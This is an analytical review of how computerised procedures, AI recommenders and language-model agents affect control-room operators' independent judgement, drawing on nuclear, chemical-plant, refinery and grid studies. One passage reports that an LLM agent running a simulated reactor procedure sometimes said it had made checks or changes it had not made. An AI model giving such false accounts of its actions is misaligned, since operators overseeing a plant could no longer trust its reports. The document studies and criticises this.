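In *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies*, Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994) tested whether crews with good symptom-based procedures need only the ability to read and follow them. They ran 38 sessions on the training simulators of two plants. Up to 11 crews from each plant took part, including all those then on shift, and they used ordinary written procedures with no advisory system.

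The researchers simulated two emergencies, each in two versions. In the first emergency, reactor water leaked into a neighbouring system outside the containment building. In the second, the steam generators lost all their water during a leak in the pressurizer's relief valve, the type of valve that stuck open at Three Mile Island.

Every version included something the steps did not cover. One procedure told the crew only to find and isolate the leak. In another case, the plant had a procedure for this kind of leak, but some crews could not reach it because the symptoms were not present when they got to the steps for checking them. A computer that evaluated each step once, in order, would have missed the procedure too. Software that kept monitoring earlier steps might have found it, and operators who tried an early French system asked for that feature.

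The leaking relief valve was hard to recognise because the crews were also cooling the reactor circuit. Water shrinks as it cools, which lowers pressure and level much as a leak does. In one version, only five of eight crews identified the leak. One crew never realised there was a leak, even when a steam bubble formed in the reactor and pressure fell to 500 psi. They blamed the closure of a line that normally draws water out of the circuit, which might have explained a rising level but not a bubble.

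Crews also used their own understanding of the plant to catch mistakes in following the procedure. In three sessions, a crew missed a branch and continued down the wrong path. Each time, the crew noticed two steps later, when they reached an instruction to confirm an automatic action that they knew should not have happened.

In each version, at least one crew (about a tenth of the crews) failed to identify the problem. The simulated plant stayed safe, and the procedures would eventually have led even these crews to protect the core. Roth and colleagues conclude that operators need to assess the plant for themselves even when they have detailed procedures, though they accept that one could also blame the particular procedures and rewrite them. They deliberately chose difficult emergencies, so we can't infer from the results how often real events go beyond what the procedures cover.

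In the leaks outside containment, some crews split up, with one group following the procedure while the other looked for the leak. These crews reached the cooldown procedure after an average of 33 minutes, compared with 52 minutes for crews that alternated between the two jobs. The crews chose how to organise themselves, so the faster ones may just have been better. But if splitting up does help, a computerised procedure could be useful simply because it frees someone to investigate.

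### Speed, errors and teamwork on a screen

The NRC review collected the early comparisons of computerised and paper procedures. Three of them show how mixed the results were.

| System | Participants | Speed with the computer | Errors with the computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuosheng plant, Taiwan | Professional crews | Faster in 16 of 18 responses | About half as many |
| Halden project, first version | 14 reactor operators | Slower to open the procedure, no faster to carry it out | No significant difference |
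| Halden project, revised version | 16 licensed operators, in pairs | Slower first response, same completion time | A quarter as many in a loss-of-coolant accident, no difference in a tube rupture |

The error counts are weaker evidence than they seem. At Kuosheng, researchers counted an error whenever a crew departed from the computer's path, but they told only the crews with the computer to follow it word for word. Researchers also scored the revised Halden system against a single best sequence of actions. By that standard, an operator makes an error by sensibly looking ahead in a procedure or skipping a step that would do harm.

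Speed is also ambiguous. Operators may have been slow with the first Halden system because they did not yet trust it and double-checked its information. If so, a trusted system saves time partly because operators verify less.

Computerised procedures changed teamwork more than designers expected. When crews at one plant trained on a new system in a full-scope simulator, supervisors found they could run a procedure almost alone. The operators at the panels no longer had to fetch readings for them and could watch the plant independently, which gave the crew a second view of events. But the operators talked less and wanted to know where the supervisor was in the procedure. At Kuosheng, supervisors tended to follow the whole event on the procedure screen. One ordered the same depressurisation twice because the display was slow to show that it had happened.

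The evidence conflicts on whether crews notice a wrong step. The crews in training usually did, and they checked the software's conclusions against alarms and panel indicators. But they had all learned on paper first and had walked through the reasoning themselves many times. In a study of a low-pressure injection system, operators tended to believe the computerised procedure even when it was wrong, and they kept trying to carry out recommendations that equipment failures had made impossible. A French safety assessment found that operators had difficulty disagreeing with a very detailed procedure and that, once they had overruled it, they could lose track of the basis for its later instructions.

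One risk analysis in the review shows how easily designers can overlook this. It splits the probability that a crew fails to respond correctly into three parts:

*P* = *P*₁ + *P*₂ + *P*₃,

where *P*₁ is the probability of missing or misdiagnosing the problem, *P*₂ of deciding too late, and *P*₃ of not completing the actions. The analysts expected computerised procedures to remove nearly all of *P*₁ and *P*₃. But they assumed from the start that the software helps. A fair comparison needs another term for commission errors, the probability that the software proposes a wrong step multiplied by the probability that the crew follows it. The Berlin experiments suggest that the second factor can be large.

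Few later studies have tried to measure how often crews miss faults in a computerised procedure. Jamieson and Skraaning's crews used one that worked correctly throughout. Taylor, Hildebrandt and colleagues (2018), in *Operator Response to Failure of a Computerized Procedure System*, came closer with a pilot study in a training simulator, where the software lost its ability to evaluate steps, lost the crew's place, or failed altogether. A crew can hardly miss a total failure, but a faulty step evaluation is more like wrong advice because the screen may look normal. The pilot was meant to find questions for later research, so it does not reliably show how often crews miss such faults.

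The NRC review concludes that computerised procedures can speed crews up and reduce their mental workload, and may reduce errors in moving between steps. It found that only two of the studies were described well enough to judge, and both had weaknesses. A later study, covered in the next section, also compared screen and paper procedures in a simulated chemical plant.

### Finding, explaining and writing procedures

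A language model could do three jobs with procedures, the first of which is finding the right one from a description of the plant's state. An operator can check the model's choice quickly, because a screen can show each procedure's entry conditions beside the current readings. The most likely mistake is choosing a similar but wrong procedure, such as the one for a small tube leak when the readings already meet the entry conditions for a ruptured tube.

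A language model could also explain a step. Plants and reactor vendors keep background documents that give the reasons for steps, which the procedures leave out to avoid clutter. Quoting the right passage helps the operator judge whether the step still serves its purpose, but an invented reason could persuade the operator to drop a step that matters. In both cases, the operator still has the approved text for comparison.

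That safeguard disappears when the model writes a new procedure. Lee, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model agent for nuclear reactor operation assistance*, connected a language model to documents, a prediction module and the controls of a reactor simulator. Their agent can carry out commands as well as give advice. In one experiment it dealt with an abnormal concentration of boron, which helps control the reactor by absorbing neutrons. In the other, without further training, it wrote a new procedure that paralleled a manual the researchers had supplied.

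Engineers write ordinary procedures before an upset, without knowing what a model will recommend, so the operator can be somewhat more confident in the model's advice when the two agree. If the model writes the procedure during the upset, the advice and the procedure come from the same source, so their agreement adds very little confidence. The original manual helps only where the new procedure copies it. Where they differ, the operator cannot tell from the manual whether the change is a necessary adaptation or a mistake, and has only the plant's readings and their own knowledge to go on.

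The NRC found that emergency procedures were likely to have defects where a plant lacked a writing team from several disciplines or an independent review. A procedure that a language model generates for immediate use has neither, but reviewing it before use would restore that check. When two procedures conflicted at Indian Point, the crew stopped the cooldown until they had an approved change. A language model could draft such a change in seconds, and engineers could then review it before the crew used it.

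Even with an approved text, a language model can be a poor substitute for conventional procedure software. In an earlier study, three of the same researchers gave an agent a written procedure for lowering a simulated reactor to 90 percent power and raising it again (Lee, Kim and Yu, 2025, *LLM-Based Integrated Control Agent System for Nuclear Reactor*). The agent asked for approval before each step, but occasionally then reported checks or changes that it had not made. Approving a step in advance does not protect against this, so the operator has to check the plant afterwards to see whether anything changed.

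Language models can also lose track of instructions. In *Empirical Evaluation of Single-Agent and Multi-Agent LLM Systems for Nuclear Reactor Control*, Cha, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o a 26-step procedure for shutting down and restarting a simulated reactor. Over 100 runs each, a single agent had a completion rate of 66 percent, and a team of three agents that separated planning, approval and execution had 78 percent. The researchers define completion rate as the share of successful runs, but the exact figures do not correspond to whole numbers of runs, so they may include partial success. The single agent failed mainly because it lost constraints that it had looked up earlier. In the team, the approving agent caught some errors but sometimes rejected plans until the run stalled.

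GPT-4o dates from 2024 and is far weaker than current models, so these rates are probably out of date. This type of failure is still worth testing for, because a conventional computerised procedure can keep a caution in effect for as long as it applies. Neither experiment measured whether a human operator would have noticed the errors.

### A recommendation to skip a step

The second version of the feedwater emergency that Roth and colleagues ran shows how hard it can be to judge advice to skip a step. The crews restored water to the steam generators by an unusual route, then returned to the reactor-trip procedure, as the rules required. One of its steps called for closing the valves they had just opened to let the water in. All eight crews that went through the procedure left the valves open, most without discussion.

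The procedure's 1,830 psi step then called for safety injection because the pressure was too low. Suppose a language model advised the crew to skip the step because their own rapid cooldown had lowered the pressure, there was no leak, and injection could make them lose the water supply they had just recovered. All seven crews that reached the step came to the same conclusion unaided. Five were right, but in the other two cases the relief valve was leaking and the crew needed the injection.

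The cooldown was real in all seven cases, so an operator who confirms it learns nothing about whether there is also a leak. The operator needs readings that a leak would change but a cooldown would not. The relief valve empties into a tank, and two crews found their leak from signs in that tank. Checking how far the water is below its boiling point also helps, although one crew without a leak read 60 degrees on one meter and 20 on another. A rising pressurizer level is weak evidence against a leak. For both crews that wrongly skipped the step, a steam bubble in the reactor later pushed the level up, as happened at Three Mile Island.

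Procedure adherence here means treating the step as binding until plant evidence gives the crew a reason to set it aside. The operator reads the step and its purpose, looks for signs of a leak, and asks the supervisor to agree. One crew without a leak did this well. They checked the pump seals, containment pressure and radiation, and the reactor water level, and the supervisor consulted two senior colleagues. A crew that skips the step also needs to decide what would make them return to it. For example, another supervisor told an operator to report if they could not hold the pressurizer level, in which case the crew would inject.

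One of the two crews that had wrongly skipped the step recovered when its technical adviser noticed that the water was too close to boiling. In the other crew, most members knew the scenario and only passed on readings, so the supervisor had to interpret them alone and had not found the leak when the session ended. Two cases are weak evidence, but they are a reason to be careful about replacing a colleague with a model, particularly if the model's earlier advice supported the mistake.

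There is also a good case against rigid adherence. In the same emergency, five crews without a leak saw the pressurizer level fall below 4 percent, the threshold at which the procedure required immediate injection. One crew complied and risked losing the water supply again. Roth and colleagues also mention an anecdote from a training exercise in which a crew followed a step that undid a critical function they had just restored. The guidance behind these procedures includes a warning about this danger and an instruction to use judgement. A language model that found that passage at the right moment would help the crew adhere to the procedure's purpose.

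Crews can also be too passive when a procedure gives them a choice. In the first version of the emergency, a caution allowed them to start injection if conditions degraded. Most did not realise they had this discretion and let conditions worsen until they reached a numerical limit. Strict adherence is defensible because procedures exist to prevent core damage and need not give the best response to every fault, but crews who followed the steps by rote in this case would have let the reactor's water level fall below 40 percent before they acted.

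Good advice might have helped most with the judgement crews found hardest, which was how far the cooldown should lower the pressure. They did not know because they had little experience of supplying the steam generators by this route. Software with a model of the plant could calculate the expected drop, and a language model could warn the crew that the actual drop was larger and suggest checking the relief tank. The plant would still need a rule for what happens if the crew disagree, but such a warning is safer than advice to skip injection. If the warning is wrong, the crew lose a few seconds reading a gauge, whereas wrong advice to skip injection can leave a leaking reactor without the water it needs.

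## An AI recommender tested in a simulated formaldehyde plant

Researchers in Turin, Dublin and elsewhere built software that calculates how a plant should respond to a fault and turns the result into advice. They had volunteers use it to run a simulated formaldehyde plant. The software is not a language model, but the experiment is still useful here because the researchers recorded how aware the volunteers felt, how well they answered questions about the plant, and what happened to the plant, and these measures did not agree.

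### The people, the upsets and the four kinds of support

The simulated plant makes formaldehyde from methanol and air and has 80 alarms, some of them deliberately irrelevant. The 92 volunteers had an average age of 25, according to *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024). Most were master's students in chemical engineering, with a few doctoral candidates and professors. After a short video and 30 to 45 minutes of training, each person handled three upsets of 15 to 18 minutes, always in the same order.

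The easiest upset was a pressure-control failure. Nitrogen stopped flowing into the methanol tank while a pump kept drawing methanol out, so the pressure fell and the tank could implode. Participants had to set the nitrogen flow by hand. A harder one was a nitrogen-supply failure. Participants had to switch to a backup that took two minutes to start, and slow the pump in the meantime. The hardest was a cooling failure with a flood of alarms. The manual control for the cooling water failed too, so participants had to call a supervisor and keep the reactor from overheating while a colleague repaired the fault outside.

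The researchers divided the participants into four groups of 23.

| Group | Alarms | Procedures | AI recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | All white | Paper | No |
| Coloured alarms | Coloured by priority | Paper | No |
| Screen procedures | Coloured by priority | On screen | No |
| AI | Coloured by priority | On screen | Yes |

Each group had one more kind of support than the group above it in the table, so the effect of the AI is the difference between the last two rows. People in the AI group could follow the recommender, the procedures or both.

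### How the recommender reaches its advice

*Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) bases its recommender on a *dynamic influence diagram*. This is a network of plant variables, the probabilities that link them, the operator's possible actions and the cost of each bad outcome. Most of the probabilities come from the physical equations of the process.

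The software finds faults by looking for readings that do not fit together. For a set of readings *e*₁ to *e*ₙ, it calculates

conflict = log [*P*(*e*₁) × … × *P*(*e*ₙ) / *P*(*e*₁, …, *e*ₙ)].

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the nitrogen controller is on automatic 90 percent of the time and the nitrogen flow is low 10 percent of the time. If these were unrelated, they would coincide 9 percent of the time. In the model they coincide only 1 percent of the time, because a working controller keeps the flow up. The ratio of 9 percent to 1 percent is 9, and its logarithm is positive, so the software flags a conflict. It then tests possible faults by adding them to the evidence. A broken controller is rare but makes this combination likely, so adding it makes the logarithm negative, and the software reports it as the fault.

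To choose an action *a*, the software considers each state *h* that the plant may be in and calculates the expected utility

*EU*(*a*) = Σ *U*(*a*, *h*) × *P*(*h* | *e*),

where *U* is the value of taking that action in that state and *P* is the probability of the state given the readings. A tank explosion, for example, counts as a loss of about a million dollars. The software repeats this in one-minute steps up to ten minutes ahead and recommends the actions with the highest expected utility.

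The diagram gives ranges. In the pressure-control failure, it recommends a nitrogen flow of 4 to 7 cubic metres an hour. A second program then suggests an exact value, in this case 5.6. It learned through *reinforcement learning*, or trial and error, with a penalty for straying from the target. If its value falls outside the range, the software discards it and shows only the range. A similar limit could be useful for numbers that a language model proposes.

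The recommender shows the participant the fault, its possible consequences and a short list of steps. Ordinary procedures begin with troubleshooting and end with monitoring, but the recommender lists only the necessary actions. This saves time but removes the steps where the operator would have checked the diagnosis.

Unlike a language model, the diagram can recommend only actions that its designers included, and engineers can trace each fault it identifies to particular readings. It covers little of the plant because modelling the whole process was too much work. To handle the cooling failure, the researchers built a small model of just that failure. The recommender was tested only on faults it was designed for, so the results probably make it look better than it is.

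### Faster reactions and weaker answers

Mietkiewicz and colleagues compared 23 people who had on-screen procedures with 25 who also had the AI. The timings come from 21 people in each group.

| Measure | Without AI | With AI | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to take manual control, pressure-control failure | 276 s | 107 s | Yes |
| Time to take manual control, nitrogen-supply failure | 267 s | 63 s | Yes |
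| Time to take manual control, cooling failure | 190 s | 117 s | No |
| Time before the temperature ran away, cooling failure | 788 s | 680 s | No |
| Self-rated awareness | – | About the same | No |
| Probed awareness | – | Lower | Yes |

The AI made people much faster in the two easier upsets. In the cooling failure, people with the AI also tended to take manual control sooner, but then tended to lose control of the temperature sooner. Neither difference in the cooling failure is significant.

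Participants rated their own awareness after each upset using a questionnaire called SART. They rated how demanding the situation was (*D*), how much attention they could supply (*S*) and how well they understood it (*U*), and the overall score is *U* − (*D* − *S*). None of the ten ratings differed significantly between the groups, so a company that relied on this questionnaire would have concluded that the AI had no downside.

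To probe participants' awareness of the situation, a researcher asked them three questions during the upset, using a method called SPAM, and scored each answer from 1 to 5. The AI group scored lower overall. Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest that this group relied too much on the AI, while people who worked through the procedures took longer but came to understand the situation better.

However, the groups answered different questions. Participants without the AI had to say which alarm needed attention first, and later why an alarm had sounded and what they planned to do, while those with the AI had to say what its suggestion was about and whether it was clear. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) also report in *Experiment data* that the AI group got its questions at different times, right after particular actions. The researchers also knew which group they were scoring.

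After participants had acted, the researcher asked them all the same last question: what did they think would now change in the plant, and why? The AI group scored significantly lower on this too, so differences in question wording cannot explain the whole drop. This question is also the most relevant to operator independence, because someone who cannot say what their action should do will struggle to notice that it has not worked. The finding still needs to be replicated by researchers who score the answers without knowing which group they came from.

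*Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) analyses the same comparison. Its abstract and conclusion say that awareness rose with the AI, but its results show that awareness was lower on both measures. Eye tracking showed that people with the AI looked more at its suggestions and less at the procedures, but there are no recordings for the first 20 participants.

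Abbas and colleagues also found that, within the AI group, people who set the controls closer to the AI's values tended to score higher on probed awareness. But two of the three questions were about the advice, so anyone who paid attention to it had an advantage in answering them. The correlation therefore doesn't show that following the advice improves understanding.

Mietkiewicz and colleagues say that the AI reduced workload, but their evidence is limited. The overall score on NASA-TLX, a standard workload questionnaire, did not change, and only the frustration score fell. Heart rate was lower in the AI group, but this result was based on 31 people and was of borderline significance.

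### How people used the advice

Many people in the AI group ignored the recommender and used the screen procedures they had trained with. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) report in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* that some turned to it only when they realised they had no time for the full procedure. Others followed both at once, became confused when the two seemed to conflict, and then tended to give up on the AI. Some who did follow the AI accidentally skipped crucial steps and failed to fix the fault.

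Amazu and colleagues recommend hiding the suggestions until the operator asks for them, and encouraging operators to use their own judgement first. This would protect independence much as the early French procedure software did, but it would lose some of the AI's speed advantage. In the pressure-control failure, the AI group acted almost three minutes sooner, partly because the advice could arrive before the alarm. The experiment did not test hiding the advice until it is requested, which makes most sense where the plant leaves operators time to think.

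### The full comparison of four groups

*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) covers 87 of the 92 participants. It compares each group with the next and counts how many people failed, for example by letting the tank pressure trigger a shutdown.

The AI group again reacted faster than the screen-procedure group in the two easier upsets, and had fewer alarms. In the nitrogen-supply failure, its settings were more accurate and the consequences were milder. But failure rates did not differ significantly between the groups in any upset. The AI group also got better grades for "overall performance", but in the two easier upsets the grade depends on how quickly people cleared the alarm, so it largely repeats the speed result.

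Colouring the alarms by priority helped more in the hardest upset, the cooling failure, where significantly fewer people failed than with white alarms. Moving the procedures from paper to screen made little difference. Participants finished adjusting the nitrogen sooner in the pressure-control failure, but failed about as often. Only three of the 31 tests in that comparison were significant, and one or two would be expected by chance alone.

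Amazu and colleagues then estimated each group's chance of success with two statistical models, a logistic regression and a Bayesian network, which is a simpler type of model related to the recommender's diagram.

| Upset and model | Baseline | Coloured alarms | Screen procedures | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure control, Bayesian | 99% | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| Pressure control, logistic | 94% | 96% | 96% | 97% |
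| Nitrogen supply, Bayesian | 69% | 87% | 86% | 91% |
| Nitrogen supply, logistic | 79% | 84% | 87% | 89% |
| Cooling, Bayesian | 22% | 52% | 36% | 31% |
| Cooling, logistic | 31% | 38% | 43% | 45% |

For the cooling failure, the Bayesian model ranks the AI group third and the logistic model ranks it first. The Bayesian ranking is more believable because the logistic model gives the group number a single weight across all three upsets, so it can hardly represent an aid that helps in easy upsets and hurts in hard ones. But the direct comparison found no significant difference between the AI and screen-procedure groups, so the safest reading is that the AI gave no detectable help when the plant was hardest to control.

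None of these papers reports deliberately making the recommender give wrong advice. The closest case was its first suggestion in the cooling failure, to adjust the water flow by hand, which could not work because the manual control had also failed. So the experiment cannot show whether people would have caught a wrong diagnosis, a test many students failed in Berlin. It also cannot show how licensed operators would respond, or what months of use would do, since each person spent only about an hour on the upsets. Everyone faced the cooling failure last, so tiredness may have contributed to the poor results there.

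### Predicting failure from control-system logs

Eye trackers and heart monitors are impractical on an ordinary shift, but control systems already log alarms and operators' actions. Amazu and colleagues tested whether these logs could predict who would fail. Their models used which upset the person faced, which group they were in, the number of alarms, how many plant screens they opened, and when they made certain adjustments.

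The Bayesian model classified 89.5 percent of cases correctly. A program that always predicted success would have scored 72 percent, because 72 percent of the test cases were successes. The model caught about 78 percent of the failures and wrongly flagged about 6 percent of the successes.

These figures do not yet provide an early warning, because the models used totals for the whole upset, which are available only after it is over. The number of alarms, the strongest predictor in the Bayesian model, is also partly a result of failure. In the cooling failure scenario, the researchers defined failure as reaching the reactor's highest temperature alarm, and the count includes that alarm.

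The researchers also added the questionnaire scores to the logistic model. Self-rated awareness became a strong predictor of success, while probed awareness dropped out. People rated themselves after the upset, when they had some idea of how it had gone, and their ratings may simply reflect that. The result therefore may not mean that people judge their own awareness better than an observer can.

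Abbas and colleagues came closer to a live prediction. They used a hidden Markov model, which infers an unseen state, here "about to fail", from a sequence of observations. It identified failures in the cooling upset with 95.8 percent accuracy, sometimes well in advance. The model used plant measurements as well as records of the operator's behaviour. A steadily overheating reactor is a warning sign regardless of what the operator does, so it is unclear how much the behavioural records added.

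### Whether watching the operator protects independence

Abbas and colleagues want the software to use such predictions to intervene. It could warn the operator of consequences, check their actions, inform a supervisor, or ask permission to carry out the recovery itself. NuHF-Claw, a 2026 proposal for nuclear control rooms, similarly has an agent estimate the operators' strain and intervene.

There is a reasonable case for having software step in when an operator is overloaded, because the operator may not realise how much they are missing. A colleague who noticed would help, and software could do the same on a night shift with a small crew.

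Strain is a poor guide to independence. In the simulated formaldehyde plant, the people with the AI were less frustrated and had slightly lower heart rates, but they explained the plant less well. A strain monitor would not have flagged them. In the Berlin sleep experiment, the tired students followed the wrong diagnosis less often than the rested ones, so a fatigue monitor would have interrupted the more careful group.

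The monitor's definition of error matters even more. Abbas and colleagues treat the AI's suggested value as optimal and measure a participant's error as the distance from it. That is defensible in an experiment where the advice is good. In a plant, a monitor built on the same measure would flag an operator who had correctly rejected bad advice, and would press them to reconsider when their independence was most valuable. The operator would then have two systems to overrule, and their agreement would be weak evidence that the advice was right, because the monitor learned from the AI.

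False warnings would add to the problem. In the experiment, people failed in 28 percent of test cases. If working operators failed in 2 percent of upsets and the Bayesian model kept the same accuracy, only about one warning in five would concern an operator who was going to fail. Operators might learn to ignore the warnings, or begin to doubt sound judgements.

A monitor could be more useful if it checked whether operators look at the evidence. If someone accepted a diagnosis of low nitrogen flow without opening the tank screen, the software could prompt them to read the flow and pressure before acting. It would not need to estimate their state of mind or tell them the answer. Some of the Berlin students looked at a reading without taking it in, so asking operators to state the value would be better than recording that they had opened the screen.

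## Language models at a refinery, a grid operator and US nuclear plants

The volunteers in the formaldehyde experiment used their recommender for about an hour, but staff at a Texas refinery, California's grid operator and many US nuclear plants can now use AI advice or AI document search in their daily work. The grid and nuclear systems use language models, and the refinery's system probably does in part. Almost all the published information comes from the companies that sell or use the systems. They report warning times, accuracy and minutes saved, but none has published measurements of how well staff understand the plant, how often they check the advice or whether their skills have changed.

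These cases therefore cannot show whether advice has weakened anyone's independence, but they do indicate how a wrong answer might reach the plant and who would have a chance to catch it before it does.

### Four tools at the Port Arthur refinery

In October 2024 TotalEnergies began a pilot of Honeywell's Experion Operations Assistant at its refinery in Port Arthur, Texas. Its users are the console operators of the delayed coker, a unit that heats heavy leftover oil until it breaks down into lighter products and solid coke. The coke collects in drums, which the operators fill and empty in turn. Control Global's *Honeywell AI pilot aids coker unit operations at TotalEnergies refinery* (2026) reports a talk about the pilot by Thomas Klein, who works on process control at the refinery. Klein said they chose the coker partly because its operators make decisions at the console in real time.

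Honeywell built the assistant, which has four tools, on its own plant control system. Both companies say that it gives forecasts and guidance and that operators make any changes themselves.

| Tool | What it tells operators | Reported result | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam warning | Steam pressure is about to dip | Dips predicted 10 to 18 minutes earlier | Year-long trial finished |
| Drum forecast | When the drums will be ready to switch | 75% accuracy | Dropped |
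| Heater forecast | When to clear coke from the heater tubes | About 75% accuracy | Judged promising |
| Alarm guidance | What happened after similar alarms and what worked | Covers more than 300 tags | Under extended evaluation |

A tag is a named measuring point or device in the control system. Control Global does not specify the type of model. The first three tools make ordinary predictions from plant measurements, which doesn't require a language model. Klein mentioned that language models were new to him when the project began. The alarm guidance is the most likely to use one because it draws on written records and drawings.

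The steam warning has the most direct effect on the plant. High-pressure steam drives the refinery's turbines. If a boiler problem makes the pressure dip, compressors can stop, and the refinery may have to shut units down and burn off gas in a flare. Operators can prevent this by cutting the steam supply to less important equipment, but they have little time to decide what to cut.

Engineers improved the model by adding inputs such as how fast the pressure is changing and how close it is to its limit. Operators can look for the same signs on a pressure trend, and the extra minutes of warning give them time to check the boilers too. The warning may help operator independence because it shows operators where to look while they can still make up their own minds.

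The danger is that operators come to wait for the model to flag faults, as Berlin students tended to do with their aid if they had never seen it miss one. If the model missed a fault at Port Arthur, the ordinary alarm would still sound, but the operator would have lost the extra minutes before it.

The published figures are too vague to show how often the assistant's warnings are right. Control Global gives the lead time as 10 to 18 minutes, but also quotes Klein as saying that the average gain was about 18 minutes. It quotes him as saying that accuracy "increased by 85%", which may mean that it rose to 85 percent. Honeywell (2025) reported that the assistant forecast five events an average of 12 minutes before the alarm, but did not report how many events it missed or how many warnings were false. Even five successes with no misses would be weak evidence, because a model that catches only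 55 percent of events would still catch five in a row about 5 percent of the time.

Acting on a warning also makes it harder to tell whether the warning was right. If an operator cuts the steam supply and the pressure holds, either the action worked or no dip was coming. Operators acted on at least two warnings during the trial. Klein reasonably took this as proof that they can use the tool in real time, but it doesn't prove that the warnings were right.

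The drum and heater forecasts were both about 75 percent accurate, but the refinery dropped only the drum forecast. Klein explained that switching drums also depends on conditions outside the model. The heater tubes clog over 28 to 30 days, and their forecast updates every two hours, so operators have plenty of time to compare it with what they see. An error of a few hours would probably do little harm, so the same accuracy can be good enough for the heater even though it wasn't for the drums.

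Klein also said that the heater forecast closely matched operators' experience. This is a reason to trust it, although a forecast that always agreed with them would add nothing. Neither company has reported what operators did when the forecast differed from their experience, and those are the cases that matter for independence.

### Advice that experts approve in advance

The alarm guidance is the most interesting of the four tools because TotalEnergies' own experts checked and approved it. AI models prepare it offline from past alarms and responses and from the plant's piping and instrument drawings. When an alarm sounds, the operator can see what happened before and which response worked best.

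If operators see only the approved text, they avoid some of the worst problems of a chat window. The same alarm brings up the same guidance, and an expert has already checked it, without time pressure, for steps the model made up. The guidance is then more like a conventional alarm-response sheet that a language model helped to draft.

However, an expert cannot know in advance whether the guidance will fit the state of the plant when the alarm sounds. At the Toledo refinery, guidance based on past events might well have recommended draining the fuel-gas drum, because the liquid in it was usually not flammable. A careful reviewer could have added a warning to find the source of the liquid first, but only by considering unusual cases.

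Guidance on individual alarms also helps less when many arrive together, as they did at Toledo. An operator then cannot read a page about each alarm and needs to know which ones share a cause.

Expert approval makes errors rarer but more persistent. As an invented example, suppose 5 percent of 300 drafts contain a serious error and the experts catch nine out of ten of them. One or two faulty drafts would still be approved. Every operator who faced those alarms would get the same wrong advice, and might check it less because experts had approved it. But once somebody noticed the error, the company could correct it for everyone, which is much harder when a model writes a new answer each time.

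An expert who reviews hundreds of plausible texts could look at information without taking it in, as some of the Berlin students did. A text that was right when the expert approved it can also become wrong when engineers reroute a pipe or change an alarm limit, so the company has to review it again after such changes.

Klein said the guidance was most valuable to new operators, who can't yet anticipate alarms from the state of the process. New operators are also the least able to recognise when the guidance doesn't fit the situation.

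### Outage reviews at California's grid operator

Power companies must take lines and generators out of service for maintenance. For much of the western United States, the California Independent System Operator (CAISO) checks that the grid can manage without them. It receives more than 500 new requests for generator outages and 200 for transmission outages every day, and roughly 3,000 outages are active at any time.

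These figures come from *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* (Khuhro, 2026). Khuhro wrote the article after a conference panel where CAISO presented its results, and is a senior vice president at OATI, which built CAISO's AI system, Genie. Genie consists of several *agents*, programs that use a language model to carry out a series of steps towards a goal.

One agent reviews the next day's requests overnight. It compares them with past outages, checks their likely effects on the grid and the electricity market, and flags anything unusual in a report. Another answers questions about operating procedures and past data, with citations. A third watches critical outages and alerts staff if conditions change. Staff can also open a map of spare capacity across the grid. Reviewers see the evidence for each recommendation and make the final decision. Khuhro describes no agent that can switch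 grid equipment.

The news outlet Latitude Media reported that for the 2025 pilot, OATI first met with more than 200 CAISO staff about how they worked. Staff then tested four agents one at a time. Abhimanyu Thakur, an OATI vice president, said they did not want to build the whole system before checking its accuracy, because AI systems can hallucinate. Testing the agents separately is a sensible way to find errors in each one, but agents that work well alone can still pass mistakes to one another.

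Thakur also said that CAISO would first measure success by the total time staff spent reviewing outages, but that it still had to establish a baseline. Khuhro now gives a baseline of around 40 hours of analysts' time for each day's outages, or about three and a half minutes for each of 700 new requests. Genie processes more than 500 requests in under eight minutes, or about one a second. But Khuhro doesn't say how much time analysts spend now that they use Genie, so it is unclear how much time they save or what they have stopped reviewing.

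An audience member asked how to test for critical events that a model misses. The panel recommended comparing the AI with conventional methods, validating it separately for each use and each part of the grid, and keeping people as a second line of defence. People can catch what the model misses only if they still examine the requests that Genie has not flagged.

Suppose that 10 of the 500 requests each night hide a serious problem and Genie misses 5 percent of them. It would miss about 180 problems a year. If analysts examined every request and caught nine out of ten of the problems Genie missed, about 18 would get through. If they examined only the flagged requests, all 180 would get through. These figures are invented, and later reviews would catch some of the problems. But analysts have the final say in both cases, so giving them final authority does not ensure that they catch what Genie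 misses.

Khuhro gives an example of why a grid operator needs specialised AI. If someone asks which outages affect "COI", a general chatbot might answer about a certificate of insurance, whereas Genie would answer about the California-Oregon Intertie, a major transmission link. That distinction is useful, but nobody running a grid would be misled by an answer about insurance. A list that named five of the six relevant outages would be more dangerous, because it would look complete.

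Thakur described Genie picking the three most important documents for an outage out of hundreds, then the most important paragraphs in them. Khuhro reports that looking up a procedure now takes seconds instead of minutes. An analyst can open a cited paragraph and confirm that Genie quoted it correctly. But to find out whether a document Genie left out contained an exception, the analyst would have to do some of the searching that Genie was meant to save.

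Conventional grid software offers a stronger check. Alex Anderson of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory told the panel that language models invent types of data and sometimes ignore instructions. In the laboratory's design, agents run ordinary power-flow calculations, including tests of what would happen if a line or generator failed after a recommended action. These calculations can expose advice that the physics of the grid rules out, but they would not expose an outdated outage record if the agent and the calculation both used it. Anderson warned that stale data can lead to invalid answers and even cascading failures.

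Khuhro counts "situational awareness gained" among Genie's results. The main evidence is the map of spare capacity, which CAISO did not have before. The map probably helps people see shortages sooner, but the article reports no test of whether they also understand what a shortage means or what will follow. Asking staff how aware they feel would not answer this question, as the formaldehyde experiment showed.

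Genie does most of its work well before an outage begins, so staff have time to correct mistakes. The agent that monitors critical outages as conditions change is closer to live operation. In *eGridGPT* (2024), a US national laboratory proposes going further, with a language model that would suggest actions to grid operators and simulate them before recommending the best one. An operator who received such a recommendation during a disturbance would have far less time to question it than an analyst has with Genie's nightly report.

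### Document search at nuclear plants

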